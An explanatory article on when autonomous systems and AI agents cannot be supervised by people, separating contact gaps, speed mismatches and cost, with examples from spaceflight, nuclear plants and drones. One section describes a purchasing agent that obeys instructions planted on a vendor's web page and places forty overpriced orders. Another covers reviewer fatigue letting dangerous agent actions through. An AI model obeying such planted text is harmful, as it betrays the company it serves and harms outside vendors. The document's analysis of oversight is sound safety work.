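# Impossible, too slow or too expensive: when autonomous systems cannot be supervised by people

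## What is human supervision, and why might a system go without it?

Human supervision of an autonomous system is a person's ability to set the system's goals, approve or veto its actions, stop it, and correct it afterwards. Engineers have studied such supervision since the 1960s in settings such as power plants, aircraft and spacecraft. The same questions now arise about AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. People often describe particular systems as impossible to supervise, but their reasons are very different for a rover on Mars and a software agent in a data centre.

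Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, and a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover there, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. That delay rules out "joy-sticking", or steering the rover live, as NASA JPL explains in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). People still direct the rover by planning its drives in advance. For 28 years, human drivers have studied the terrain, planned a route as a series of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan for the rover to execute. In December 2025 the team let an AI model choose the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, but engineers still ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

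A stop command can reach the software agent in a fraction of a second, so distance is no obstacle to supervising it, but human attention is limited. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks a person can stay in the loop with a small group of them, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that, Davenport (2026) writes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, no person or group could keep track of what the agents are doing. His figure is a guess and he offers no measurement for it, but he cites a mathematics project on which OpenAI used about 10,000 agents. The number of agents is a choice, unlike the distance to Mars, and Davenport wants large swarms outlawed rather than left to run unsupervised.

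### What a supervisor does, and when

Supervision includes setting a system's goals and limits, approving particular actions, watching, vetoing, stopping the system if necessary, and reviewing what it did. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch. A system that needs approval waits until a person acts, while a system under a veto goes ahead unless a person acts, even if the connection to that person has dropped. An older scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps, where at one step the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next the human gets a limited time to object. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind between them.

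Watching a system achieves little by itself. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see what to do and when, control over their own conduct, and the intention to reduce the risk. An onlooker lacks the power, and so does someone with a broken stop button. Boredom can take away the self-control, as in their example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text) has a comparable list for high-risk systems, requiring that the people assigned to oversight be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

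These jobs are also done at different times. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025), who also use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, sort methods by whether they work before, during or after the system acts. Baum and Laux name three kinds of corrective oversight to match. In anticipatory oversight, people set constraints and authorisations in advance. In synchronous oversight, a person watches in real time and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, people review the system periodically, for instance through daily logs, and the review changes what the system does next time.

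*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous oversight in a statistics course at a German university. For three months, eight tutors reviewed the conversations that 159 students had with an AI learning assistant, and each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. Students had already read the assistant's answers by the time the tutors commented, so the comments could only improve later answers. The lecturer held the comments back and used them for a single update. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

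Software developers already supervise coding agents at all three times. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use these agents at work. They found developers configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning with it, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, and all were from well-resourced organisations. The interviews are therefore better evidence that developers can work this way than that most of them do.

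A system can therefore lose one function at one moment and keep the rest. Baum and Laux give the example of a car. The driver must confirm each lane change, which is a gate. The car picks its own route, but the driver can override the choice. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any person to correct. Someone can still supervise the braking in advance by adjusting its sensitivity and the distance at which it triggers. Baum and Laux count this as oversight only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits during its working life. They consider a setting that no one can revisit to be ordinary design.

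The rover fits the same pattern. Baum and Laux judge a delayed check by whether the correction can arrive before the action takes effect, however much time has passed. A twenty-minute signal delay therefore rules out steering the rover live, but people can still approve the next day's route.

A system may be unsafe to run even if some supervision is still possible, because the functions that remain may be too weak. As Manheim and Homewood point out, limits fixed in advance are enough on their own only where engineers can describe the relevant situations beforehand. These limits become unreliable when the context changes or the system's scope of action is unrestricted. Review afterwards helps most where someone can undo the damage, as when a bank catches a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it. Since some functions may remain, the claim that a system "cannot be supervised" is incomplete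 until someone specifies which function is impossible and at what point.

### Three situations behind one word

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive over a communication link, and bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. A link with low latency but very little bandwidth may deliver a stop command promptly yet be useless for video, so a person could halt a machine that they cannot properly see.

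How good the link has to be depends on the job. Teleoperation, in which a person somewhere else directly and continuously controls a machine's movements, usually needs plenty of data and very little delay. Remote assistance is less demanding, because the machine does its own driving and a person responds to its queries or gives it guidance. The British standards body makes this distinction in its vocabulary for automated vehicles (BSI, 2023), which defines remote driving as performing the driving task in real time. It defines remote assistance as information or advice, and excludes both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention, so a company's remote assistants may be unable to brake its vehicles.

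People sometimes call supervision impossible because no message can pass between person and machine for a period, as when a spacecraft is behind a planet. During such a contact gap, people cannot approve or veto the machine's actions or stop it remotely. They can still give it instructions beforehand and review its record once contact returns.

In other cases the communication link may work perfectly, but the person is too slow because the loop time exceeds the available time. The available time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to irreversible harm. The loop time is the time it takes for a signal to reach a person, for the person to decide, and for the command to return and take effect. Manheim and Homewood describe a "speed mismatch" when harm comes sooner than a person can understand and react. Their everyday example of a system too fast for human oversight is the control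 of a car's fuel injection.

In the remaining situation, money could buy an arrangement that lets a person act in time, but somebody does not want to pay for it. The arrangement might be more staff, a better link, fewer machines per person, or machines that pause for an answer, so it can mean delay and lost output as well as wages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the problem of speed. It says that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that even where oversight remains possible, it can impose significant costs and undercut the main attraction of agents, which is that they operate autonomously. Manheim and Homewood also separate the two, writing that limits set in advance can be the only viable strategy because of the system's speed or because of "the economics of requiring human involvement".

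Cost can be a respectable reason to leave a system unsupervised. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text-adventure game built on AI models, where further oversight or control would arguably be wasted effort. They add that developers find it easy to call their products harmless without thinking about it. An argument about cost needs figures for what supervision would take and what it would prevent, but people tend not to ask for them once they are told that supervision is impossible.

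One machine can be in all of these situations within an hour. A driverless car might have to brake before a remote person could react, lose its signal in a tunnel, and then stop at a blocked road, where a person could advise it if the operator has hired enough staff.

### The dispute over full autonomy

If nobody can supervise a system in a given place, the choice is between running it unsupervised and not using it there. Paying for supervision is a third option when it is possible but expensive, and anyone who wants to run the system unsupervised then has to justify not paying.

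In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a well-known case against running AI systems without supervision. They reviewed agent products and research and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They grade systems on five levels.

| Level | What the AI model does | Who is in control |
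|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | The person |
| Router | Determines the basic flow | The person sets how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Determines how functions are executed | The person sets what is done, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | Controls repetition and whether the program continues | The person sets which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
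| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and executes new code | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the capability of writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". They use this threshold because, on the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches its developers did not foresee, and may override human control. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would outweigh these risks, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and the error was discovered only because people checked one warning system against another.

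Their scale grades systems by what they can do, not by whether a person can reach them. A rover out of radio contact need not count as fully autonomous if people wrote every function it can run. A coding agent, however, may write and run new code while its user watches and can stop it at any moment. The table's wording puts that agent on the top level, but the written definition excludes it if its user has confined it to limits set beforehand. The case against full autonomy is much more persuasive under the written definition, which is narrower, because the table's wording also covers tools that developers do supervise.

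Mitchell and colleagues answer two views opposed to their own. One treats all agents alike, without distinguishing levels of autonomy. The other supports full autonomy because it would help people understand human intelligence, offset human error, or come with a general AI able to work on problems such as hunger and climate change. They do not discuss places where supervision is impossible, though they list work in surroundings hazardous for humans, such as defusing bombs, among the benefits of robotic agents. But a place too dangerous for people to enter is often easy to reach by radio, and bomb squads drive their robots from a safe distance. The paper therefore does not address the argument from extreme settings, which holds that some places allow no supervision, so someone has to build agents that work without it.

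The opposite assumption, that people can supervise a system, gets just as little scrutiny. Policy documents and product instructions routinely ask for a human in the loop, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that whether oversight is possible in a given system "is rarely questioned". They worry about people who are nominally in charge but have stopped reading what they approve. Manheim and Homewood do raise the question, and propose that developers document each method of supervision, the conditions that make it feasible and the ways it can fail. A developer who says that no supervision is feasible could provide the same documentation.

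## How can one tell which of the three situations a system is in?

Since one machine can pass through all three situations within an hour, it makes sense to test one decision at a time, such as when to brake or which order to place. Three questions, taken in order, show which situation applies:

1. Is there a contact gap longer than the available time? If so, there is no link.
2. If not, is the loop time longer than the available time? If so, a person is too slow.
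3. If neither is true, a person can act in time. Supervision is possible, and the open question is its price.

When someone answers "no link" or "too slow", it helps to ask what they assumed could not change. A relay, a cable, a slower machine or a person placed nearer might make supervision possible, and then the obstacle is the cost of that change.

### Measuring the times

Nuclear engineers have long compared times in this way to decide what they can leave to human operators. In its guidance on fires at power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the available time with the sum of diagnosis time and implementation time. During diagnosis, operators work out what is wrong and decide what to do. During implementation, they fetch equipment, walk to the right place, do the job and check that it worked. The loop time of a remote machine has much the same parts, except that a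 signal travels instead of the operator.

Available time starts at the first detectable sign of a failure, so a better sensor can lengthen it even if the failure unfolds just as fast. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, instead measures the time from the failure itself to the hazardous event.

If the loop time is only slightly shorter than the available time, people may still fail to act in time. The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions. Plants therefore have to show that there is time to spare for problems a rehearsal may leave out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or an operator who is uncomfortable in a breathing mask. For the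 same reason, the loop time used in the test should be one that people almost always achieve, not their best.

Loop time also includes any wait for a person's attention. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine one operator looking after four remote vehicles over a radio link with practically no delay. They assume each intervention takes 161 seconds, the average from an earlier study of remote driving. If the vehicles need help one after another, the last goes unmonitored for more than eight minutes. Timing only the signal would miss nearly all of that delay. More operators would shorten it, so when a person is "too slow" because of a queue, the underlying problem is cost.

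Nickerson and Skiena measure delays and contact gaps on a single scale called communication distance. A car that will be in a tunnel for another six minutes is six minutes away, and the distance shrinks as it nears the exit. This scale helps when contact returns before the harm occurs, because the wait uses up part of the available time and the loop has to fit into the rest. The test still has separate questions for gaps and delays because they have different remedies. For example, a relay can close a gap but cannot shorten a person's reaction time.

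### An invented example: a digger on the Moon

Suppose a company operates a digger on the Moon from a control room on Earth. The digger is moving at 0.5 metres per second when its camera detects the edge of a pit one metre ahead. For simplicity, suppose the digger stops instantly on command.

At that speed the digger reaches the edge in 2 seconds, so the available time is 2 seconds. A radio signal takes about 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back (Turyshev, 2026, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*). If the driver on Earth needs 1.5 seconds to react, the loop time is 2.56 + 1.5 = 4.06 seconds. The link is working, but a person is too slow to supervise the digger, because the stop command arrives about 2 seconds after it has gone over the edge.

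That answer assumes that the digger's speed is fixed. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the available time is 1/*v* seconds, and a driver can stop the digger if 1/*v* is more than 4.1, which means a speed below about 0.24 metres per second. The company could therefore have a person supervise every metre of the drive by going at roughly half the speed, though the job would take about twice as long. The company may have good reasons to avoid that delay, but those reasons concern cost.

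Other changes would work too:

- A camera that spotted the edge from 2.1 metres away would give the driver 4.2 seconds at full speed.
- A driver within about 75,000 kilometres of the digger, less than a fifth of the distance to Earth, could also stop it at full speed, since the signal would need no more than half a second for the round trip.

*Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) considers having people drive lunar rovers from a station in orbit around the Moon. Supervision that is too slow from Earth is often fast enough from somewhere closer. But keeping people in space is expensive. For data centres in orbit, Turyshev argues that sending people makes sense only when faster and more flexible repairs are worth more than the fixed costs of life support, radiation protection and a way home. In his cost cases, dedicated staff become worthwhile at several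 hundred megawatts or more, and he recommends that a first one-megawatt cluster fly without a crew.

The loop time of 4.1 seconds is also optimistic. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017), which tested rover drivers with a 2.6-second delay, calls that delay a best case because it counts only light's travel time. Turyshev notes that even in low Earth orbit, where light needs only milliseconds, video encoding, ground routing and authorisation add larger delays. One extra second would cut the digger's highest safe speed to about 0.2 metres per second. If the driver might be busy with another digger for 161 seconds, the safe speed would fall to about six millimetres per second, and hiring a second driver would be well worth the money.

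The company would probably let the digger brake by itself. Turyshev thinks lunar delays make supervised machines that limit their own movements a better choice than continuous joystick control. People would still set the distance at which the brakes trigger, as they do for a car's emergency braking, and they could take days to decide.

Now suppose the digger can reach Earth only through one relay satellite, and the relay fails for two hours. Ten minutes into the outage, a motor starts to overheat and will be ruined in 40 minutes unless it is shut down. Contact will not return for another 110 minutes, so the driver cannot make that decision in time. If the same fault had begun ten minutes before the outage ended, the driver would have had half an hour to deal with it. Whether the driver can step in therefore depends on how much of the outage remains when the fault begins, not on its total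 length.

During the same outage, the digger finishes its trench and needs a new place to dig. Nothing breaks if it waits, so a person can choose the site once contact returns. The expense of supervising this decision is up to two hours of idle machinery plus the time of whoever chooses. The digger has now been in all three situations while moving no more than a few metres.

The site can wait only because the digger has a safe default, which is to stand still. Nickerson and Skiena show how much a safe default matters, using the example of three cars that need a remote driver at every traffic circle. If the cars have to keep moving, someone must space them so that no two are in a circle at once. If they can pull over, each waits until the driver is free.

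### Asking what was held fixed

The American Nuclear Society's design standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) gives criteria for deciding whether an operator may carry out a safety action or equipment must do it automatically. It also covers cases in which a change to the plant would remove the need for the automatic action. An engineer who finds that people are too slow can therefore either automate the action or alter the plant so that people are fast enough.

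Some changes cost very little. For a convoy that loses contact in tunnels, Nickerson and Skiena suggest spacing the vehicles so that at least one is always outside the tunnel and can pass messages to the rest over short-range radio. Dedicated relays and cables can cost far more, but the reasoning is the same.

An estimate of the time people have to act may also rest on a convenient assumption. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes nuclear plants that wanted to replace automatic equipment with human action, whereas people deploying AI agents usually want the reverse. At Prairie Island, engineers found in 1995 that an emergency water intake could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The owner planned for operators to shut off nonessential uses of the water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not rated for earthquakes would survive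 and keep supplying water for at least an hour, and the NRC took enforcement action.

At Salem Unit 2, the owner adopted a new procedure for switching over the emergency cooling supply, which assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small coolant leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could complete the switch in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the analysis had left out plausible operator errors. A company that would rather not pay for supervision can make the opposite error, by running its system too fast for any person to follow and then presenting that speed as unavoidable. In both cases, the remedy is to ask for the assumptions and for trials with real people.

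The answer can also depend on when someone asks. During the outage, the driver on shift cannot launch a second relay and so has no link to the system. The mission's planners could have bought a second relay, so the lack of contact may excuse the driver but not the planners.

In some cases, no practical change would make human supervision possible. Slowing down helps only if the machine sets the pace, and a spacecraft falling towards a planet cannot pause while its controllers think. No relay can make a signal travel faster than light, either. In other cases a change is possible but so expensive that people may reasonably call supervision impossible. How expensive it must be to justify that description is partly a legal and philosophical question.

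### Is the supervision worth its price?

Once a person can act in time, someone has to decide whether that person's attention is worth paying for. A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it prevents on average. Reviewing a decision pays if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the review, *p* is the chance that the action is a bad one, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action, and *L* is the loss if it goes ahead.

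In an invented example, a company's AI agent orders supplies. A clerk who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes checking an order, so *c* is $2. One order in a thousand is bad, and the clerk catches half of the bad ones. If a bad order loses $10,000, a review prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5, so it is worth the $2. If a bad order loses $1,000, the review prevents only 50 cents of loss, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is a loss of $4,000, so the company could sensibly check only its large orders. The cost *c* should include wages, delay and the cost of good orders that the clerk wrongly rejects. For the digger waiting for a new site, the idle hours might cost much more than the person who chooses the site.

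The idea predates AI agents. Papadakis applied to manufacturing the statistician W. E. Deming's criterion that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reach the same all-or-nothing result for agents in the simplest version of their model, where a company reviews every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) sets the choice separately for each state an agent can be in and weights it by how often the agent reaches that state. Sending fewer decisions to a person saves money but increases exposure to the agent's errors.

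#### Errors that repeat

The rule assumes that errors in different actions are independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing planted instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. Deming's criterion has the same weakness, since Papadakis lists as a critical assumption that no parts come from a batch made while the process was out of control.

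To allow for this, Darapaneni and colleagues add a term for how errors spread. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm of one such action and *β* the strength of the spreading, the average cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

When harm is 80 per cent of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review nothing if *β* is zero, but about 92 per cent of actions if *β* is 1.5. The formula is conceptual, and nobody has measured its parameters in a working system, but it shows how far the simple rule can mislead.

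Repeated errors also make spot checks worthwhile. Suppose one order in a thousand is still bad and loses $1,000, but bad orders now come in runs of forty, and catching one ends the run. Checking a random tenth of the orders costs 20 cents per order placed and saves about 59 cents, although the company would check none under the simple rule. Checking every order costs $2 per order and saves just under a dollar.

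This calculation assumes that the clerk has an independent chance of noticing each bad order. If the planted text makes all forty look normal, the clerk may pass every one, and a second clerk with the same information may do no better. Turyshev gives a similar warning about robots that repair each other. If four robots each work 95 per cent of the time, at least two should be available 99.95 per cent of the time, but he calls that figure optimistic because the robots may share software, rails and power.

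#### Chances that nobody knows

The rule needs a figure for *p*, which may not exist for a new agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions and every failure before release, because they build agents to be flexible. Testing long sequences thoroughly also costs more than most companies that deploy agents can afford.

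Even experienced risk analysts can be wrong by a wide margin. NRC's *Item B-17* considers whether to replace some operator actions in nuclear plants with automatic controls. The analysts assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands and that trained operators under high stress would fail once in 100. They put the cost at $72 million across 143 plants. They acknowledged that a more specific analysis could change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. In the purchasing example, a factor of ten would reverse both answers. Checking the $1,000 orders becomes worthwhile if one order in a hundred is bad, and checking the $10,000 orders stops being worthwhile if only one in 10,000 is bad.

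A company can estimate *p* × *d*, the product the rule needs, from the share of its own reviews that catch a bad action. But rare errors take a long time to measure. If the clerk catches half of the bad orders, it takes about 6,000 reviews without a catch to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one order in a thousand is bad. At $2 each, those reviews cost $12,000. A clean record could also mean that the clerk has stopped reading, which the company could check by planting a few orders it knows are bad. The factories that Papadakis studied hoped to improve their processes until they no longer needed to inspect every item, but several had not managed it after a long time.

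The reviewer's chance of catching an error is uncertain too. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people who see only an agent's outputs miss some kinds of error, and they favour supervision while the agent is working. The chance may also fall as the number of reviews grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, to a minimum of 20 per cent. The test set was 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 42 per cent got through when the reviewer was sent 64 per cent of all actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. If real reviewers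 tire in a similar way, each extra review makes the other reviews worse, and the $2 does not account for that.

#### Losses that fall on other people

A company that applies the rule will tend to count only its own losses. Suppose a bad order costs the company $1,000 and other people $9,000. A $2 review that prevents $5 of loss on average saves the company only 50 cents, so the company would consider it a waste of money. In the case of the forty orders, the rival vendor loses sales, and if the supplies matter for safety, workers may bear some of the risk. Neither the vendor nor the workers agreed to let an agent place the orders. Darapaneni and colleagues add that some actions benefit outsiders, and a full account would subtract those benefits from the losses.

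Liability can make the company count the other $9,000, but only if someone can trace the loss to its cause. That is difficult when the vendor's page, the model, the agent's spending authority and the monthly review all contributed. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore argue that any liability rule depends on a record linking each action to the data, the reasoning and the permission behind it.

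## When is there really no link, and what can a system do then?

A contact gap begins when something blocks a signal or drowns it out, usually a planet or moon in the way, the Sun, sea water, rock, or deliberate jamming. The gaps differ in how long they last, whether anyone can predict them, and what it would take to get a message through.

### What blocks a signal

Radio signals cannot pass through a planet or a moon, so an orbiter loses contact each time it goes behind the body it circles, usually for between a few minutes and an hour. The Apollo command module lost contact for about 48 minutes of each two-hour orbit of the Moon. Engineers can calculate these gaps far in advance. On the surface, a gap can be permanent. The Moon always keeps the same face towards Earth, so a machine on the far side never has a direct radio link to a control room.

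The Sun interrupts contact with Mars about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of it, an alignment called solar conjunction. The hot, ionised gas around the Sun interferes with radio waves passing through it, even when the Sun does not cover Mars, as NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* explains. Controllers worry more that a spacecraft might act on a garbled command than about losing contact. They stopped sending commands from about 7 to 21 June 2015, when Mars appeared within two degrees of the Sun, according to NASA JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun* (2015). The pause in 2019 lasted ten days.

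Part of the link to Mars spacecraft survives during solar conjunction. NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) describes plans for several spacecraft to keep trying to send data home during the 2019 conjunction. NASA temporarily stops sending commands because a corrupted command could be worse than none.

Even a communications gap whose dates are known years ahead can come when a spacecraft is already in trouble. In early December 2025 NASA lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studies the Martian atmosphere. The Curiosity rover's team photographed the sky on 16 and 20 December to look for it and found nothing. Solar conjunction then halted commanding and communications with all Mars missions from 29 December to 16 January, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*. NASA resumed its attempts to reach the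 orbiter afterwards (NASA, 2026).

Sea water blocks radio because it conducts electricity. The signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which in metres is roughly

*δ* = 503 / √(*σf*)

where *σ* is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre, and *f* is the frequency in hertz. At one megahertz the skin depth is 25 centimetres. At 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres, which is enough for navies to reach submarines near the surface, but such low frequencies carry very little data.

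Sound travels much further under water than radio does. An acoustic modem can send a few thousand bits per second over several kilometres, so a vehicle within range still has a link, though a poor one. Sound travels through water at 1,500 metres per second, so an operator 7.5 kilometres away waits ten seconds for the answer to a question. Beyond acoustic range, the vehicle has no link until it surfaces, often some hours later, and operators can plan for that gap.

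A vehicle under an ice shelf may be out of contact for its whole dive, which can last a day or more, because radio travels poorly through sea water and the vehicle cannot surface to use it. Radio passes through glacier ice fairly well, so scientists can use radar to map the ground beneath ice sheets.

Rock absorbs radio waves, and bends in a tunnel block signals travelling along it. An underground machine loses contact until it comes back or something extends the network, such as radio beacons that robots drop as they go. With a good map, operators can predict these gaps, but they can't predict a roof collapse.

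Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that a machine uses, strongly enough for its receiver to miss the real signal. Distance matters a great deal. With similar antennas and open ground, the ratio of noise to signal at a drone is

*J*/*S* = (*P*<sub>j</sub>/*P*<sub>s</sub>) × (*d*<sub>s</sub>/*d*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *P*<sub>j</sub> and *P*<sub>s</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*<sub>j</sub> and *d*<sub>s</sub> are their distances from the drone. If both transmit at the same power, and the drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from the jammer, the noise is 100 times stronger than the command. The gap may last seconds or as long as the jammer keeps running. It is the least predictable of all, because an opponent chooses when it starts and will probably choose the moment when contact matters most.

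### Links that people have bought back

Landers that needed contact with Earth could not operate on the far side of the Moon until China put a relay satellite beyond it. Queqiao, launched in May 2018, orbits a point some 65,000 kilometres past the Moon, with a line of sight to both the far side and Earth. In January 2019, Chang'e 4 made the first soft landing on the far side, communicating with Earth through Queqiao. A larger relay satellite, Queqiao-2, followed in March 2024 and supported Chang'e 6, which brought back the first samples from the far side that June.

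China paid for a dedicated spacecraft and its launch each time, and the landers depended on the relay to work. A message relayed through Queqiao travels roughly 515,000 kilometres each way, so the round trip takes about 3.4 seconds, and a driver on Earth would be even slower to stop a digger on the far side than on the near side.

A relay could also send messages round the Sun. If it travelled along Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the planet or behind it, neither leg of the route would pass near the Sun. At conjunction, a message between Earth and Mars would cover about 3.2 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, compared with 2.5 times in a straight line, and would take 27 minutes rather than 21. No space agency had launched such a relay by early 2026, and a pause of two or three weeks every 26 months is a weak reason to pay for one. Like the digger's missing second relay, this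 gap is a matter of cost for mission planners.

Under ice, a cable can provide the link. Nereid Under Ice, a vehicle built by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, first dived beneath Arctic sea ice in 2014. It unspools an optical fibre about as thin as a hair, and its designers meant it to work up to 20 kilometres from its ship. A pilot on the ship sees live video and can steer. But the vehicle can go no further than its fibre allows, the ship has to stay nearby, and the fibre can snag or snap. If it does, the vehicle has to rely on sound and on instructions for getting back by itself.

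In 2022 Ran, an untethered underwater vehicle operated by the University of Gothenburg, travelled more than 1,000 kilometres back and forth beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica, reaching 17 kilometres into the cavity. An optical fibre might have stretched that far in a straight line, but it would have been very hard to manage on a long survey with many turns. In January 2024 Ran failed to return from a dive under the same ice shelf, and nobody could see what had gone wrong.

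In Ukraine, soldiers use optical fibre to defeat jamming. Russian forces began flying attack drones on fibre in 2024, Ukrainian forces followed, and by 2025 both armies were using them in large numbers. The drone unwinds the fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common in 2025. Radio jamming does not affect this link, and the drone gives off no control signal for the enemy to detect.

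The spool is heavy, however, which leaves less capacity for batteries and explosives. The pilot has to avoid sharp turns and trees, and cannot fly the drone farther than the fibre reaches. Fibre helps concealment in one way, but the length left on the ground may lead enemy soldiers back towards the launch site. An army that can accept these limits can keep a person in control of a drone where jamming would otherwise be a reason to let it choose its own targets.

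### Safe defaults, step by step

Even a well-planned link can fail, so machines need a safe default. The digger only had to stand still, but other machines need several steps to reach a safe state they can stay in.

A spacecraft's version is called safe mode. The details vary, but the usual sequence runs as follows:

1. The onboard computer detects a serious fault, or a timer runs out because no command has arrived for a set period, often several days.
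2. It abandons the planned sequence of activities and switches off instruments and anything else it can do without.
3. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun, to keep the batteries charged and the temperature within limits.
4. It points an antenna towards Earth, or switches to one with a wider beam, and transmits a simple signal.
5. It waits for controllers to work out what happened and tell it to resume.

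The computer can take all of these steps without diagnosing the fault. Safe mode works because most spacecraft can coast for days or weeks without damage.

An aircraft cannot wait in the same way. When a large drone has received no signal for a preset number of seconds, it typically tries to regain the link, perhaps by climbing or switching to a backup radio. In the United States it also sets its transponder to code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know its pilot has lost contact. It then follows a route that the pilot loaded before or during the flight, circles at an agreed place in case the link returns, and lands if it does not. Controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way because they know what the drone will do next, so a drone that chose its own shorter route home might be more dangerous, even if it were more efficient.

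The equivalent for driverless cars is a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that has a fault, or meets conditions it was not designed for, first checks what it can still do. If its sensors and steering work well enough, it may leave the road or pull over to the kerb. Otherwise, it may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Losing contact need not trigger this, since a car that drives itself can often continue to a better stopping place without a remote adviser.

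A default response can be wrong for the situation. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Moving to the kerb is sensible after most collisions, but the car had not recognised that a person was underneath it.

### Does a lost link call for more freedom or less?

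When NASA knows that it won't be able to command its Mars spacecraft, it gives them less to do. Before the 2019 conjunction, it planned simpler "to-do" lists for all of them, and Curiosity was to stop driving. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), Perseverance stayed parked for several weeks in 2023, while rovers and orbiters went on collecting limited data. The spacecraft followed commands that people had sent in advance.

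This caution is cheap. A pause of 14 to 18 days every 26 months takes up about 2 per cent of a rover's working time, and the rover can still make measurements while it stands still. Where waiting costs more, the answer may change. In simple terms, waiting is the better default if

*hT* < *pL*

where *h* is the harm done by each hour of waiting, *T* is the number of hours until contact returns, *p* is the chance that acting alone goes wrong, and *L* is the extra loss if it does. Suppose an idle digger costs its owner $300 an hour, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it would pick a site that ruins $100,000 of equipment. In a two-hour outage, waiting costs $600 and acting alone costs $1,000 on average, so the digger should wait. In a two-week outage, waiting costs about $100,000. The owner would then have good reason to let the digger choose, and an equally good reason to have bought a second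 relay.

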